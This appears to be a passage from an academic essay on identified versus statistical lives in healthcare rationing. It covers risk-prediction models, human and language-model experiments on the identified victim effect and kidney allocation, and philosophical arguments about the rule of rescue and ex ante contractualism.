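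At 40%, most of the 20 will survive, so the model has identified people in danger but not which of them will die. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) compares firing a revolver once at someone, with one of its six chambers loaded, with destroying a sealed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The probability of killing someone is the same, but the person facing the revolver certainly exists, whereas there may be nobody in the box. The authority can write to each of the 20 patients, because all of them exist, but even in principle it cannot write to "the eighth person in the group to die", because perhaps only six will die.

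### The facts, the model's accuracy and who sees the score

Suppose the 20 people share an inherited heart defect. They were in danger before anybody ran the model, just as the miner is trapped before anyone notices the mine has collapsed. Stefánsson's account supports this view, since he counts people as identified if somebody could in principle identify them, whether or not anybody has. If new evidence suggests that a woman called Daphne is more likely to survive than her doctors believed, she will welcome the news, but her prospects were already that good.

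This assumes that a 40% risk can be a fact about a patient. Someone who thinks physical laws settle every outcome in advance might say that some of the 1,000 people were always going to die and the rest were always safe, so "40%" measures only the authority's ignorance. Stefánsson avoids this conclusion by adopting a theory on which chances are part of whichever summary of how the world behaves best balances simplicity against detail and accuracy. A rule that gives a tossed coin a 50% chance of landing heads belongs in such a summary, even if the laws of physics fix how each toss will land.

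If only the available evidence mattered, the authority could keep all 1,000 people statistical by leaving the model switched off. Stefánsson makes a similar point with a vaccine that will kill one child at random and an oracle that offers to name the child. Someone who wants the risk to be equal on the available evidence would have to refuse the offer, and would even pay to avoid hearing the answer. But Stefánsson's own view also has an odd consequence. It implies that this vaccine is preferable to one known to kill a particular child, even if the oracle names the random victim before anyone chooses. He acknowledges that some people will probably disagree.

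In practice, the authority has to rely on the model to estimate the risks. A model is well calibrated if about 40% of the people it scores at 40% die, and about 5% of those it scores at 5%. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model distinguishes between people. A model that scores everyone at 1% is perfectly calibrated in this population and singles out nobody. Two well-calibrated models can also give the same man different scores. One that uses his age and blood pressure may score him at 5%, while another that adds a heart scan scores him at 40%. Both scores can match the death rates of the groups in which the models place him. He would count as identified under one model but not the other, even though his heart is the same.

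An inaccurate model could be worse for people than leaving them as statistical lives. Suppose only two of the 20 die, along with eight of the other 980. The authority would have focused on a group with few of the victims, while the other eight looked safer than they had before. Even if the model is accurate, the authority should expect two deaths among people it has classed as low-risk.

Who receives the scores also matters. Żuradzki defines an identified person as one whom a decision-maker has identified in advance. A committee that sees only the totals in the table knows that 20 people are in danger but not who they are, whereas a nurse with the list can telephone them. If software sends out the appointment letters and no member of staff reads the list, the danger is just as concentrated, but nobody knows enough about the 20 to feel a special duty towards them. Żuradzki's definition does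 not settle whether the software could count as the decision-maker.

The answer therefore depends on which part of "identified" is meant. Whether the 20 are in unusual danger is a matter of fact. The model's accuracy determines whether the authority has good reason to believe they are, and access to the scores determines who can respond. Access matters most for the merger claim. Policymakers and clinicians share information about individuals only if the policymakers receive the list, or something close to it, before they decide. If the list goes only to clinics, the committee is still making a rule for statistical people.

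### The patient as a statistical individual

A risk score gives some information about individuals to a committee that used to know only the total number of expected deaths. But it may lead a doctor who has already met a patient to see her less as an individual.

Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, argue that machine learning represents each person as a "statistical individual". A model stores a person as a list of values, such as age, income and address. It then infers what else is probably true of that person from what happened to people with similar values, the person's reference class. Adding values narrows the reference class, but the result is still an estimate based on other people. A bank may refuse someone a loan because similar people tend to default, even though this applicant never would.

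Some of the values seem to have little to do with the person. Bjerring and Busch describe ASTA, a model, no longer in use, that was built to assess which unemployed Danes were at risk of staying out of work for a long time. Its 50 inputs included whether people allowed the job centre to text them, what time of day their meetings usually took place, and the longitude of their home. Bjerring and Busch's rough test of whether a property relates to a person is whether she would mention it in the relevant part of her autobiography, and few people would mention their longitude to explain a long spell of unemployment.

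The test works less well in medicine. Few people would include their creatinine level in their life story, but the MELD score for liver patients uses it because it helps predict who will die without a transplant. Patients have more reason to worry about facts that the model leaves out but that would change the meaning of an input. Bjerring and Busch give the example of a jobseeker who appears unwilling to receive emails because someone has hacked his account. In another of their examples, a bank's model counts a loan applicant's recent overdrafts against him, although he believes he is reliable now because they taught him to manage money.

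The sociologist Carol Heimer drew a related contrast in "Cases and Biographies" (2001), which draws on her research in newborn intensive care units. Doctors understood each baby as a case, comparing its condition with those of other babies they had treated. Parents couldn't make that comparison, but they had watched one child hour by hour and sometimes noticed things about the child's health that the doctors had missed.

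An institution can compare thousands of cases because each consists of standard attributes. A biography puts events in order and includes circumstances and motives. Suppose the 52-year-old woman with cancer missed three appointments last year. A model that associates missed appointments with poor results on the new drug will predict a smaller benefit for her. Her doctor knows she was nursing her dying husband at the time and has not missed an appointment since his funeral.

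Cases and biographies also help answer different questions about fairness. In "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished treating people justly in comparison with one another from giving each person what she is due, whatever others receive. An auditor who wants to know whether a payer treats similar patients alike needs standard records, and life stories would make the comparison harder. But the records alone may not show whether the payer has judged this woman correctly, because they do not include her reasons for missing appointments.

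Heimer's research shows that doctors treated patients as cases long before computers were involved. A good doctor moves back and forth between seeing a patient as a case and seeing them as a person with a biography. A risk score could make doctors do this less often, particularly if they see the score before meeting the patient and have only a few minutes to question it.

The same prediction can therefore make a patient more identified to one decision-maker and less to another. The committee used to see 1,000 interchangeable people and can now pick out 20 of them. A doctor who relies on the score starts to see the woman in the consulting room as one of the people who score 40%. She is still a particular, named person, but the doctor now pays more attention to her risk and less to her story.

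A language model could recover part of that story. If the doctor's letter mentions the husband's illness, the model can take it into account when interpreting the missed appointments, which a model limited to a fixed list of inputs cannot do. But if the language model gives the committee only a number, the committee will not learn about his illness.

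## How people and language models respond to identified victims

The identified victim effect is the tendency to give more help to an identified person than to people in equal need who are known only as statistics. For example, a committee that learns which 20 patients are in danger may begin to favour them over people it cannot identify, and a language model that reads a doctor's letter about one woman may favour her in a similar way. Psychologists long regarded the effect as well established, but large recent experiments have failed to find it in people. A researcher has since run versions of the same experiments on language models, and several of them showed a strong effect.

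### Victims who were chosen but not described

A photograph identifies a victim, but it also shows her age and how ill she looks, and donors may be responding to those details. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003) by telling donors only whether a recipient had already been chosen.

In a laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University started with $10 each in paper tokens. They then drew cards, half of which cost the holder all $10. Students who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew that number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12. About the same share of each group gave nothing. The difference came from larger gifts. Of the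 students who drew the number first, 46% gave at least half of their money, compared with 19% of the others.

The researchers repeated the test with a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. At public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for an unrelated survey and then read a letter describing four unnamed families. Some letters said the charity had already decided which family needed the house most, and others said it would decide later. Neither version identified the family. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had decided and $2.33 when it had not.

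Researchers often express such a difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect size is about 0.6 for the laboratory result and about 0.26 for the charity result.

These experiments changed less than the phrase "identified victim" suggests, because the two versions of each differed only in whether the beneficiary had already been chosen. In both versions, every loser had already lost the money, and all four families already needed a home. The two versions would therefore count as the same under Cohen, Daniels and Eyal's definition. If the results are sound, people respond to whether the beneficiary has been chosen, even when every possible beneficiary is already in need.

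### One child, eight children or millions

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) report the best-known experiment in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a university student centre $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a donation request from the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph and a short description of a little girl, and the other gave statistics about hunger in Africa. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

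Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect, with Jessica McClure as the example. The lesson made giving more consistent by reducing gifts to the girl, which averaged $1.36 in this group. Gifts in response to the statistics averaged $1.26, about the same as without the lesson. In later experiments, the researchers put statistics next to the girl's story or encouraged people to calculate before they decided. Across the studies, deliberate thought reduced giving to the identified victim and did not increase giving to statistical victims.

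The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked in 2005 whether the effect extends to groups. Students at the Hebrew University read about one sick child, or eight, who would die without an expensive drug. Some also saw names, ages and photographs. This information increased contributions for the single child but not for the eight. Kogut and Ritov found the same pattern with real money. If they were right, a committee might feel no special concern for all 20 high-risk patients if it saw their photographs together, but might feel it for each patient if it considered them one at a time.

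### Possible explanations

In 1997 Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested four explanations, which match the features in Kłusek's list: vividness, certainty, judging the case after the event, and concentrated risk. They found strong support only for concentrated risk. A disease that kills all 100 people in a village disturbs us much more than one that kills 100 people across a country. A single identified victim is the extreme case because she makes up her whole group. Small (2010) describes the same pattern as a bias in which people give more weight to the proportion of lives saved than to the number.

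People who respond to proportions would feel more concern about the 20 patients whom the health authority's model singled out than about the original 1,000, even though fewer deaths are expected among the 20. But concentrated risk cannot explain the Habitat for Humanity result, because the letter listed the same four families either way.

Another possible explanation is that people react to a particular person with sympathy or distress but treat statistics as a matter for calculation. The evidence for this is mixed. Small and colleagues found no significant difference in how upset or sympathetic people felt after reading about the girl or the statistics. But feelings correlated most strongly with donations among people who read about the girl without the lesson (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). Kogut and Ritov found more distress about a single identified child than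 about the others. Small and Loewenstein asked 42 students how sympathetic and responsible they felt after reading the Habitat letter, and their answers did not depend on which version they had read. The students may have felt less involved because they were not giving away any money.

A victim who has already been chosen may also give people a clearer reason to act. Small and Loewenstein cite an experiment about a bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Most people wanted to bet again when they imagined they had won the first bet, and also when they imagined they had lost it, but most declined when they did not yet know the result.

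Being identified can also hurt a person. In a later study, the same two researchers found that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers, and punished them more, than unidentified ones. A patient whose record suggests that he caused his own illness might therefore fare worse with a committee that knows who he is.

### Larger studies and failed replications

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. The average effect was small for single identified victims (d of about 0.10) and close to zero for groups. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024), Majumder, Tai and colleagues point out that the three studies in this set with the most statistical power, including one with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect.

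Even a correlation of 0.10 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies in 2023 with a method that corrects for this bias. They estimated a correlation of 0.002, which is practically zero, and found that the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

They also repeated the experiment with the girl and the statistics, using hypothetical donations and a plan they published before collecting data. Identifying the victim again made no detectable difference. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the original experiment's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt and records it as a failure.

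Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion criteria set in advance. Participants said how much of a hypothetical $5 they would give to save one sick child or eight. The average was about $3 in every condition. Names and photographs had no detectable effect on the amount given, either for one child or for eight.

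Both replications have weaknesses. Neither involved giving away real money. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, participants could offer at most $5, and about 36% offered all of it to identified American children. Kogut and Ritov had let people name any amount, which leaves more room for a difference to appear. The two replications also share an author, Gilad Feldman, so the teams were not fully separate. Still, the larger study could have detected an effect much weaker than the original.

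The claim that a name and a photograph reliably make people more generous now has little support. Neither replication tested Small and Loewenstein's design, in which people gave real money to a recipient they knew nothing about. That finding is still open, but the charity result was barely statistically significant and needs to be repeated with a larger sample. The donations for Jessica McClure do not settle the question either, because nobody counts the identified children whose stories raised no money.

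Two related findings have better support. The first is that people seem to pay little attention to the number of victims. Majumder and colleagues found that eight dying children attracted about as much money as one. The second is that people favour victims from their own group. The American participants offered less for identified Russian children than for identified American children (d = 0.24).

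How far these findings apply to rationing is uncertain. Redelmeier and Tversky reported that doctors give more attention to single patients, which *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* treats as part of the same phenomenon. But someone deciding whether to donate $5 would be giving away their own money, while a doctor or committee member spends a shared budget under professional rules.

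### Language models and the $5 donation

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave the donation task to 16 models from nine companies in March and April 2026. The prompt said that the model had just earned $5 for a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars, but no money changed hands. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers, though these are much less varied than answers from that many people would be.

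The main experiment used the texts about the girl and the statistics, along with reworded versions and texts about other children. Models gave an average of $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones. The pooled effect was 0.223, about twice Lee and Feeley's estimate for people. If Maier and colleagues are right that the effect in people is close to zero, the difference between models and people is even greater.

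The average doesn't show the large differences between models. Some of these differences also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and at 0.7 its answers vary more.

| Model | Average to identified victim | Average to statistical victims | Overall d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
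| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Not calculable |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | -0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | -0.30 | -0.68 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | -0.85 | 0.44 | -1.57 |

A negative number means that the model gave more to statistical victims. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 are at the two ends of the range, but neither result is reliable. The breakdown by temperature includes only 35 answers from Kimi K2.5, compared with 130 from most models. GPT-5.2 favoured the identified victim at one temperature and the statistical victims at the other, so a company that tested it at only one temperature could misjudge how it behaves at another.

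The pooled effect also varies with temperature, from 0.243 at 0 to 0.096 at 0.7. About three-quarters of the answers came from temperature 0.7, so weighting all answers equally would give an effect of roughly 0.13. Raiyan instead weights each model equally in the pooled results, which may explain some of the gap between 0.13 and 0.223.

Several models also reached the $5 limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct gave the maximum every time, so the task could not show whether they favoured anyone. Excluding these two raises the pooled effect to 0.265. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave every identified victim $5 and might have given more if the limit had been higher.

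### The effect of training

Companies usually train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant with further training on instructions and human ratings of its answers. Raiyan argues that this later training strengthens the identified victim effect. The main evidence is that the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B (d = 1.38) than in the base version (d = 0.47).

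The dollar gap between identified and statistical victims was similar in the two versions of the model. The base model gave $3.11 to identified victims and $2.25 to statistical ones, a gap of $0.86. The instruction-tuned model gave $5.00 and $4.01, a gap of $0.99. The effect size, d, tripled mainly because it divides the gap by the variation in answers, and the tuned model's answers varied much less. The tuned model clearly gave more to both groups, by almost $2.

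A smaller pair of LLaMA models does not help show whether instruction tuning makes models favour identified people, because the base version often failed to give a usable answer and the tuned version always gave $5. Raiyan also acknowledges that base and tuned models can differ in other ways, such as the data used in training. Answering the question would require several more pairs and a task without a ceiling.

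### Asking models to reason

Deliberate thought reduced people's giving to the identified victim. Raiyan used four versions of the prompt to test whether asking models to reason before answering would have a similar effect.

| Reasoning the prompt asked for | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| About the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
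| About lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | -0.05 |

Step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the identified victim effect, even though the prompt for it mentioned how many people the money could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, but has not yet analysed the written reasoning to check. The effect rose to an extreme 6.37 in LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, largely because it almost always gave $5 to the identified victim, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the statistical victims (d = -1.10).

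The explicitly utilitarian prompt, an instruction to consider how to maximise total welfare, removed the average difference by raising donations to statistical victims by $0.40. The lesson that Small and colleagues gave to people had instead cut donations to the girl. This result could be somewhat encouraging for a health authority because it suggests that developers can correct the effect without making a model less generous. But the prompt came close to giving the models the answer, and the average difference can be near zero even when some models favour identified victims and others favour statistical ones.

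Teaching the models about the effect did not reduce it. When asked directly, they correctly described it 94.5% of the time. But after reading the same lesson that Small and colleagues had used, they gave identified victims as much as before and statistical victims $0.18 less. Raiyan compares this to the human result, but people who read the lesson had instead given less to the girl. The effect was still 0.27 when a prompt called the preference irrational and asked for consistent giving.

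Raiyan also presented both causes together, a method known as joint evaluation. When models saw only one cause, they gave $2.94 to the identified victim or $2.78 to the statistical ones. When they had to divide $5, they gave an average of $2.47 to a girl called Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund for millions of people, and kept the rest. Raiyan compares average donations and concludes that joint evaluation weakens the effect. But Rokia received almost twice as much as the fund, which suggests the opposite. Showing a model all the competing patients at once may not be enough to make it treat them evenly.

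### What the models may be responding to

The stories about identified victims also describe how a donation would help. The text about Rokia says that a gift will change her life for the better and lists food, education and medical care. The statistical text describes crop failures and displaced people but gives little idea of what a few dollars would achieve. A person or a model could therefore prefer Rokia because the benefit is clearer rather than because she is identified. This problem affects both the original experiment and Raiyan's version.

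Another of Raiyan's experiments added details one at a time. Giving the victim's age, seven, raised the average donation by $0.38, more than any other step. Adding her sex, name and location lowered it to $3.27, and a full life story raised it to $3.62. If identification itself drove donations, adding her name should have raised them. As Raiyan points out, an age of seven also makes the victim sound more vulnerable, so this step does not isolate the effect of identification.

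The size of the effect depends heavily on the text. One experiment used richer life stories about sick children in different countries. The effect was 1.26 for a child in the United States and 0.99 for a child in Mali, several times larger than in the main experiment. Identified American children received about $0.28 more than identified Malian children, while statistical victims received nearly the same amount wherever they lived.

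Models' donations also did not rise with the number of victims. They averaged $3.29 when one child was in danger and $2.38 when three million were. With full life stories, donations were about $3.60 both for one sick child and for a group of eight. Kogut and Ritov had found that identifying victims increased people's donations only for single victims, but it increased the models' donations slightly more for groups than for single victims.

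Raiyan reports that distress accounts for about 27% of the effect of identification, and empathy for about 6%, based on the models' ratings of their own reactions. The response format required models to give the donation before the ratings, so a model could have based its ratings on the amount it had already written. The figures therefore do not show that anything like distress caused the donations.

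### Choosing between patients

Three other studies of language models come closer to health care, though none of them compares identified people with statistical ones.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine models and a group of people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Both groups saw the same 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Models generally agreed with the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They disagreed more about dependants, and one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred patients with fewer of them.

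The models' choices also varied far less than people's. People chose against the majority view 17% of the time, while models chose against their own usual answers 0.2% to 6% of the time, depending on the model. Models rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers added that option. If a transplant service relied on one model, patients whom only a minority of people would choose would rarely get a kidney.

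Three of the same researchers later found the reverse pattern in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They described two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient B had damaged his health by drinking heavily, smoking or taking drugs, and patient A had not. The researchers tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the results with an earlier study of people.

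Models and people held patient B about equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But 68% of people gave the kidney to patient A, while models did so 9% of the time with reasoning and 25% without it. Most of the time, models chose at random. They also rated deciding on the basis of patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

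Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier kidney study to the design of the cases. Their two patients were medically equivalent and differed only in a fact that the models did not use, whereas the patients in the earlier study also differed in age or dependants. Changing the third option from "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" did not alter the result, so the wording is probably not the cause.

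The written reasoning supports this account. Models that rated patient B as highly responsible usually acknowledged his responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Llama 4 Scout was one exception and almost always chose patient A. Models were also much more sensitive than people to whether patient B could have known the risks. Without extended reasoning, they gave patient A the kidney in 37% of cases when patient B had known the risks and 13% when he had no access to the information.

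Preferring random allocation is defensible, and many ethicists reject using past behaviour to rank patients. But a service that used one of these models would in effect run a lottery between such patients, which most people surveyed would not have chosen. A doctor who had read the model's answer that patient B was responsible might not expect it to choose at random.

### Committees and clinicians in rare-disease cases

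*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases about rare diseases. Each case ended in a choice between two medically defensible actions. The researchers had labelled each action with the value it served: respecting the patient's wishes, doing the patient good, avoiding harm, or justice in the use of scarce resources. The models saw only the case, without the labels, and answered A or B.

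When one of the actions served justice, every model favoured it, choosing it between 57% and 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report that most of these choices favoured equal distribution over the needs of the sickest. However, they define equality in terms of whether a therapy costing $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes up a disproportionate share of the budget. A committee with a cost-effectiveness threshold reasons similarly, so a model that answers in this way may be weighing cost more than equality.

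The study also seems to show that models adopt different values for the two levels of decision-making. In three GPT models, the odds of following the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team was. If this held for the same patient, it would be evidence against the valuation part of the merger claim, because the model would be using different weights in committee than at the bedside.

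The design cannot show this, because the researchers never changed the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same. Committee cases nearly always involved justice, while a medical team decided only nine of the justice cases and an individual decided two. Respecting the patient's wishes therefore usually competed against justice, the value models favoured most, in committee cases, and against values they favoured less in other cases. This alone may explain the difference in odds.

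### Stated policies and decisions about cases

To test whether a model's policy advice matches its decisions about individual patients, a researcher would need to ask it for both. The model might first advise a committee on whether to fund a cancer drug that costs £40,000 per QALY. In a separate conversation, it would read a doctor's request to give the drug to a 52-year-old woman. If it advised the committee not to fund the drug but approved the request, its advice and its decision would conflict, unless the request gave a medical reason to treat her differently.

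None of these four studies compares a model's own policy with its decisions about identified people. Raiyan compares donations to one child with donations to a population, but never asks a model what rule should govern such gifts. Asking models to give consistently comes closest, since it tests whether a model follows a general instruction in a particular case. But the researcher supplied that instruction, and it was too vague to show which donation would break it. Describing the identified victim effect doesn't commit a model to a policy either, because someone can know about a preference and still approve of it.

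Dickerson and colleagues collected choices between pairs of patients without asking for a general rule. Zhao and colleagues had committees and clinicians decide different cases. Hosseini and colleagues asked about fairness as well as the allocation, and models that chose at random gave the consistent answer that using behaviour would be unfair. But both questions concerned the same two patients, and the fairness question came after the choice, so the choice could have influenced the answer about fairness.

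Hosseini and colleagues also cite studies of a "value-action gap", in which a model's stated values differ from its choices in particular scenarios. A value such as equality is much less precise than a coverage rule, so it is often unclear whether a choice violates it. Experiments on whether models break a rule once somebody adds details of a case come closer to testing the gap between rationing policy and decisions about identified people.

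Such an experiment would have to distinguish details that affect the expected benefit of treatment from those that don't. If the doctor's letter reports test results showing that the drug would work unusually well for the woman, approving it for her can be consistent with refusing it for the average patient. If the letter adds only her name and the ages of her children, a rule based on cost per QALY gives no reason to change the decision.

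## Arguments for and against favouring an identified person

Being in unusual danger may be a better reason for favouring someone than knowing their name or life story. Some philosophers argue that a person who will die without help has a stronger claim to it than people who each face a small risk, even if helping those people would save more lives. Their opponents reply that this treats some deaths as mattering more than others for no good reason.

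In another version of Stefánsson's trapped miner case, with different figures, the miner will die unless the mining company pays for a rescue that is certain to work. The same money would pay for safety improvements that cut each of the other 100 miners' risk of a fatal accident from 2% to 0.5%. The company cannot afford both, and the 101 miners are alike in every other way that might matter.

The improvements would save 1.5 lives on average (100 × 0.015), but the actual number is uncertain. If they have an independent 1.5% chance of saving each miner, there is a 22% chance that they save nobody, a 34% chance that they save one miner and a 44% chance that they save two or more.

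### The rule of rescue

The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in "Bentham in a Box", a 1986 paper on how committees assess medical technology. According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, he had noticed that committees were willing to judge life-improving treatments by their efficiency, but not life-saving ones. Jonsen thought the urge to rescue had great moral significance, but he also worried that it was turning into a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational" (quoted in Charlton 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*).

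As an argument for saving the trapped miner, the rule has three premises:

1. Someone who faces imminent death, and whom others can save, has a special claim to rescue.
2. This claim can outweigh a larger expected benefit to other people.
3. The trapped miner has such a claim and the other 100 do not.

People's reactions to real cases are the main support for the first two premises. In 2010 the Chilean government rescued miners from the Copiapó mine. Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, imagines a minister who refuses such a rescue because each year of life it saves would cost 20% more than the health service normally pays. The public would be outraged. Oregon met a similar reaction in the early 1990s when it ranked medical services by cost-effectiveness and surgery for appendicitis came out just below splints for a jaw disorder. Officials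 had to reorder much of the list. The physician David Hadorn argued that the data were reasonable and that the method itself had produced the result.

These reactions show that people feel obliged to rescue, but not that they are obliged to. In 2003 John McKie and Jeff Richardson offered a utilitarian defence of the rule, arguing that rescues reassure people that they live in a community that values life highly. But they also thought the rule unfair, and asked why people "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention" should have a special claim. Because the reassurance depends on people hearing about a rescue, their defence would not support favouring a miner whose rescue nobody heard about.

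Sinclair illustrates the unfairness with an example from the NHS, where panels consider requests for treatments that the standard rules do not cover. Suppose a panel meets a patient and funds her drug. A week later, policymakers publish general criteria that exclude a second patient with exactly the same condition. If their only explanation is that the panel met her and not him, he has good reason to complain.

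Sinclair concludes that identifiability matters only as a rough sign of a person's underlying risk, whether or not anyone knows about that risk. He suggests two reasons for giving priority to people at high risk of imminent death. The first is that, without help, they will usually die younger than most people. The second is that people who die suddenly lose the chance to say goodbye and put their affairs in order, which would explain why people also rescue elderly miners.

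However, neither reason clearly favours the trapped miner. If the company pays for his rescue, any of the 100 who later dies in an accident will also die young and without warning. The only difference is that the later victim is not yet at high risk.

Bettina Schöne-Seifert objects that giving priority to people at high risk would make it rational to wait until patients are seriously ill instead of screening them. Sinclair replies that people with an undetected disease are already at high risk, and screening finds them. This reply applies to patients with a hidden tumour but not to miners whose accidents depend on events that have not happened yet.

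NICE says that it cannot apply the rule of rescue, but Charlton doubts that NICE's decisions on drugs for ultra-rare diseases differ much from what the rule would require. By early 2021 NICE had appraised 13 of these drugs under its special programme and recommended all of them, including one expected to treat a single patient each year. At the higher thresholds NICE uses for these drugs, other NHS patients probably lose between 6 and 60 QALYs for each QALY gained. Charlton does not think the rule motivates NICE, but argues that NICE has not fully explained what does.

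### Comparing one claim at a time

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends priority for the trapped miner by building on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. This general theory of right and wrong holds that an action is right only if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so no number of headaches can add up to a reason to let somebody die.

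Frick's version is ex ante contractualism, the view that a policy must be justifiable to each person given that person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the argument with a similar mine. With the present figures it runs as follows:

1. The company should compare individual claims without adding them together, and satisfy the strongest.
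2. A claim to protection from a risk is weaker than a claim to protection from certain death, in proportion to the probability.
3. If the trapped miner's claim has a strength of 1, each of the other miners has a claim of 0.015.
4. The company should therefore rescue the trapped miner.

Almost everyone would accept this conclusion if only one other miner stood to gain. Frick points out that this miner's own claim does not get stronger when 99 colleagues join him.

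Frick supports the second premise with a different case. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery, but around 1,000 children will die if everyone gets it. Any parent thinking only about their own child would choose the second vaccine, so Frick argues that choosing it is justifiable to every child. A third vaccine would certainly fail for 1,000 children with a known genetic feature. Frick rejects it because those children have far stronger claims than children who would lose the use of a leg under the first vaccine.

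One objection is that the theory gives too much priority to the trapped miner. Stefánsson imagines that the improvements would cut the risk for ten million miners by ten percentage points each, which would save a million lives on average. The trapped miner would still have the strongest single claim. Frick accepts that the company should not rescue him in such a case. He says that fairness to individuals is only one kind of moral reason and a great enough loss of life can outweigh it. But he gives no method for weighing the two, so his theory does not settle whether 1.5 lives are enough. Rüger considers it ad hoc to add that fairness can be outweighed.

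Rüger's main objection to ex ante contractualism is that it lets ignorance change whom you should save. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of them fragile. You must let him shoot either at the fragile box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the hostages in them. Disfigurement lowers a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5, and death lowers it to 0. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the fragile box, her claim is by far the strongest and you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the fragile one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under ex ante contractualism, you should therefore let Zeta die, even though the two cases differ only in whether you can see who is in each box.

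The opaque boxes also make it unclear what Zeta's prospects are. Her risk of death is 1 in 26 if you think of her as "Zeta", but 100% if you think of her as "the person in the fragile box". *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* considers a principle closely related to Frick's, that you should choose the policy that gives everyone the best prospects, and argues that it is not fully defined until somebody specifies how to handle such differences.

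Other critics think a theory based on prospects neglects what happens to people in the end. Suppose the company pays for the rescue, and one of the 100 later dies in an accident that the improvements would have prevented. Under the theory, his claim was still only 0.015. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues more generally that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive compensation. John (2014) is more sympathetic in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finding that the theory matches many, though perhaps not all, common judgements about whether to help the greatest number or those at greatest risk.

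Ex post contractualism instead compares the claims people would have once the outcome is known. On this view, if the improvements would save two miners, each of them has a claim as strong as the trapped miner's, so saving the greater number takes priority. Frick takes this to mean that the company should let the trapped miner die. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist can also consider how likely the improvements are to save enough miners. In this case they have only a 44% chance of saving at least two, so even an ex post contractualist might favour the rescue. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

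### Sharing out chances of survival

Daniels bases his argument on fairness. Chances of survival are worth having, so it matters how they are distributed. Without a rescue the trapped miner has no chance, while the others have at least 98%, and that is a reason to help him. But Stefánsson quotes Daniels as saying that concentrated risk can matter "in breaking ties" but can do no more than that. Concentrated risk would decide the case if the improvements cut each miner's risk from 2% to 1%, since each option would then save one life on average. But the improvements would save 1.5 lives on average, so there is no tie and Daniels's argument does not support the rescue.

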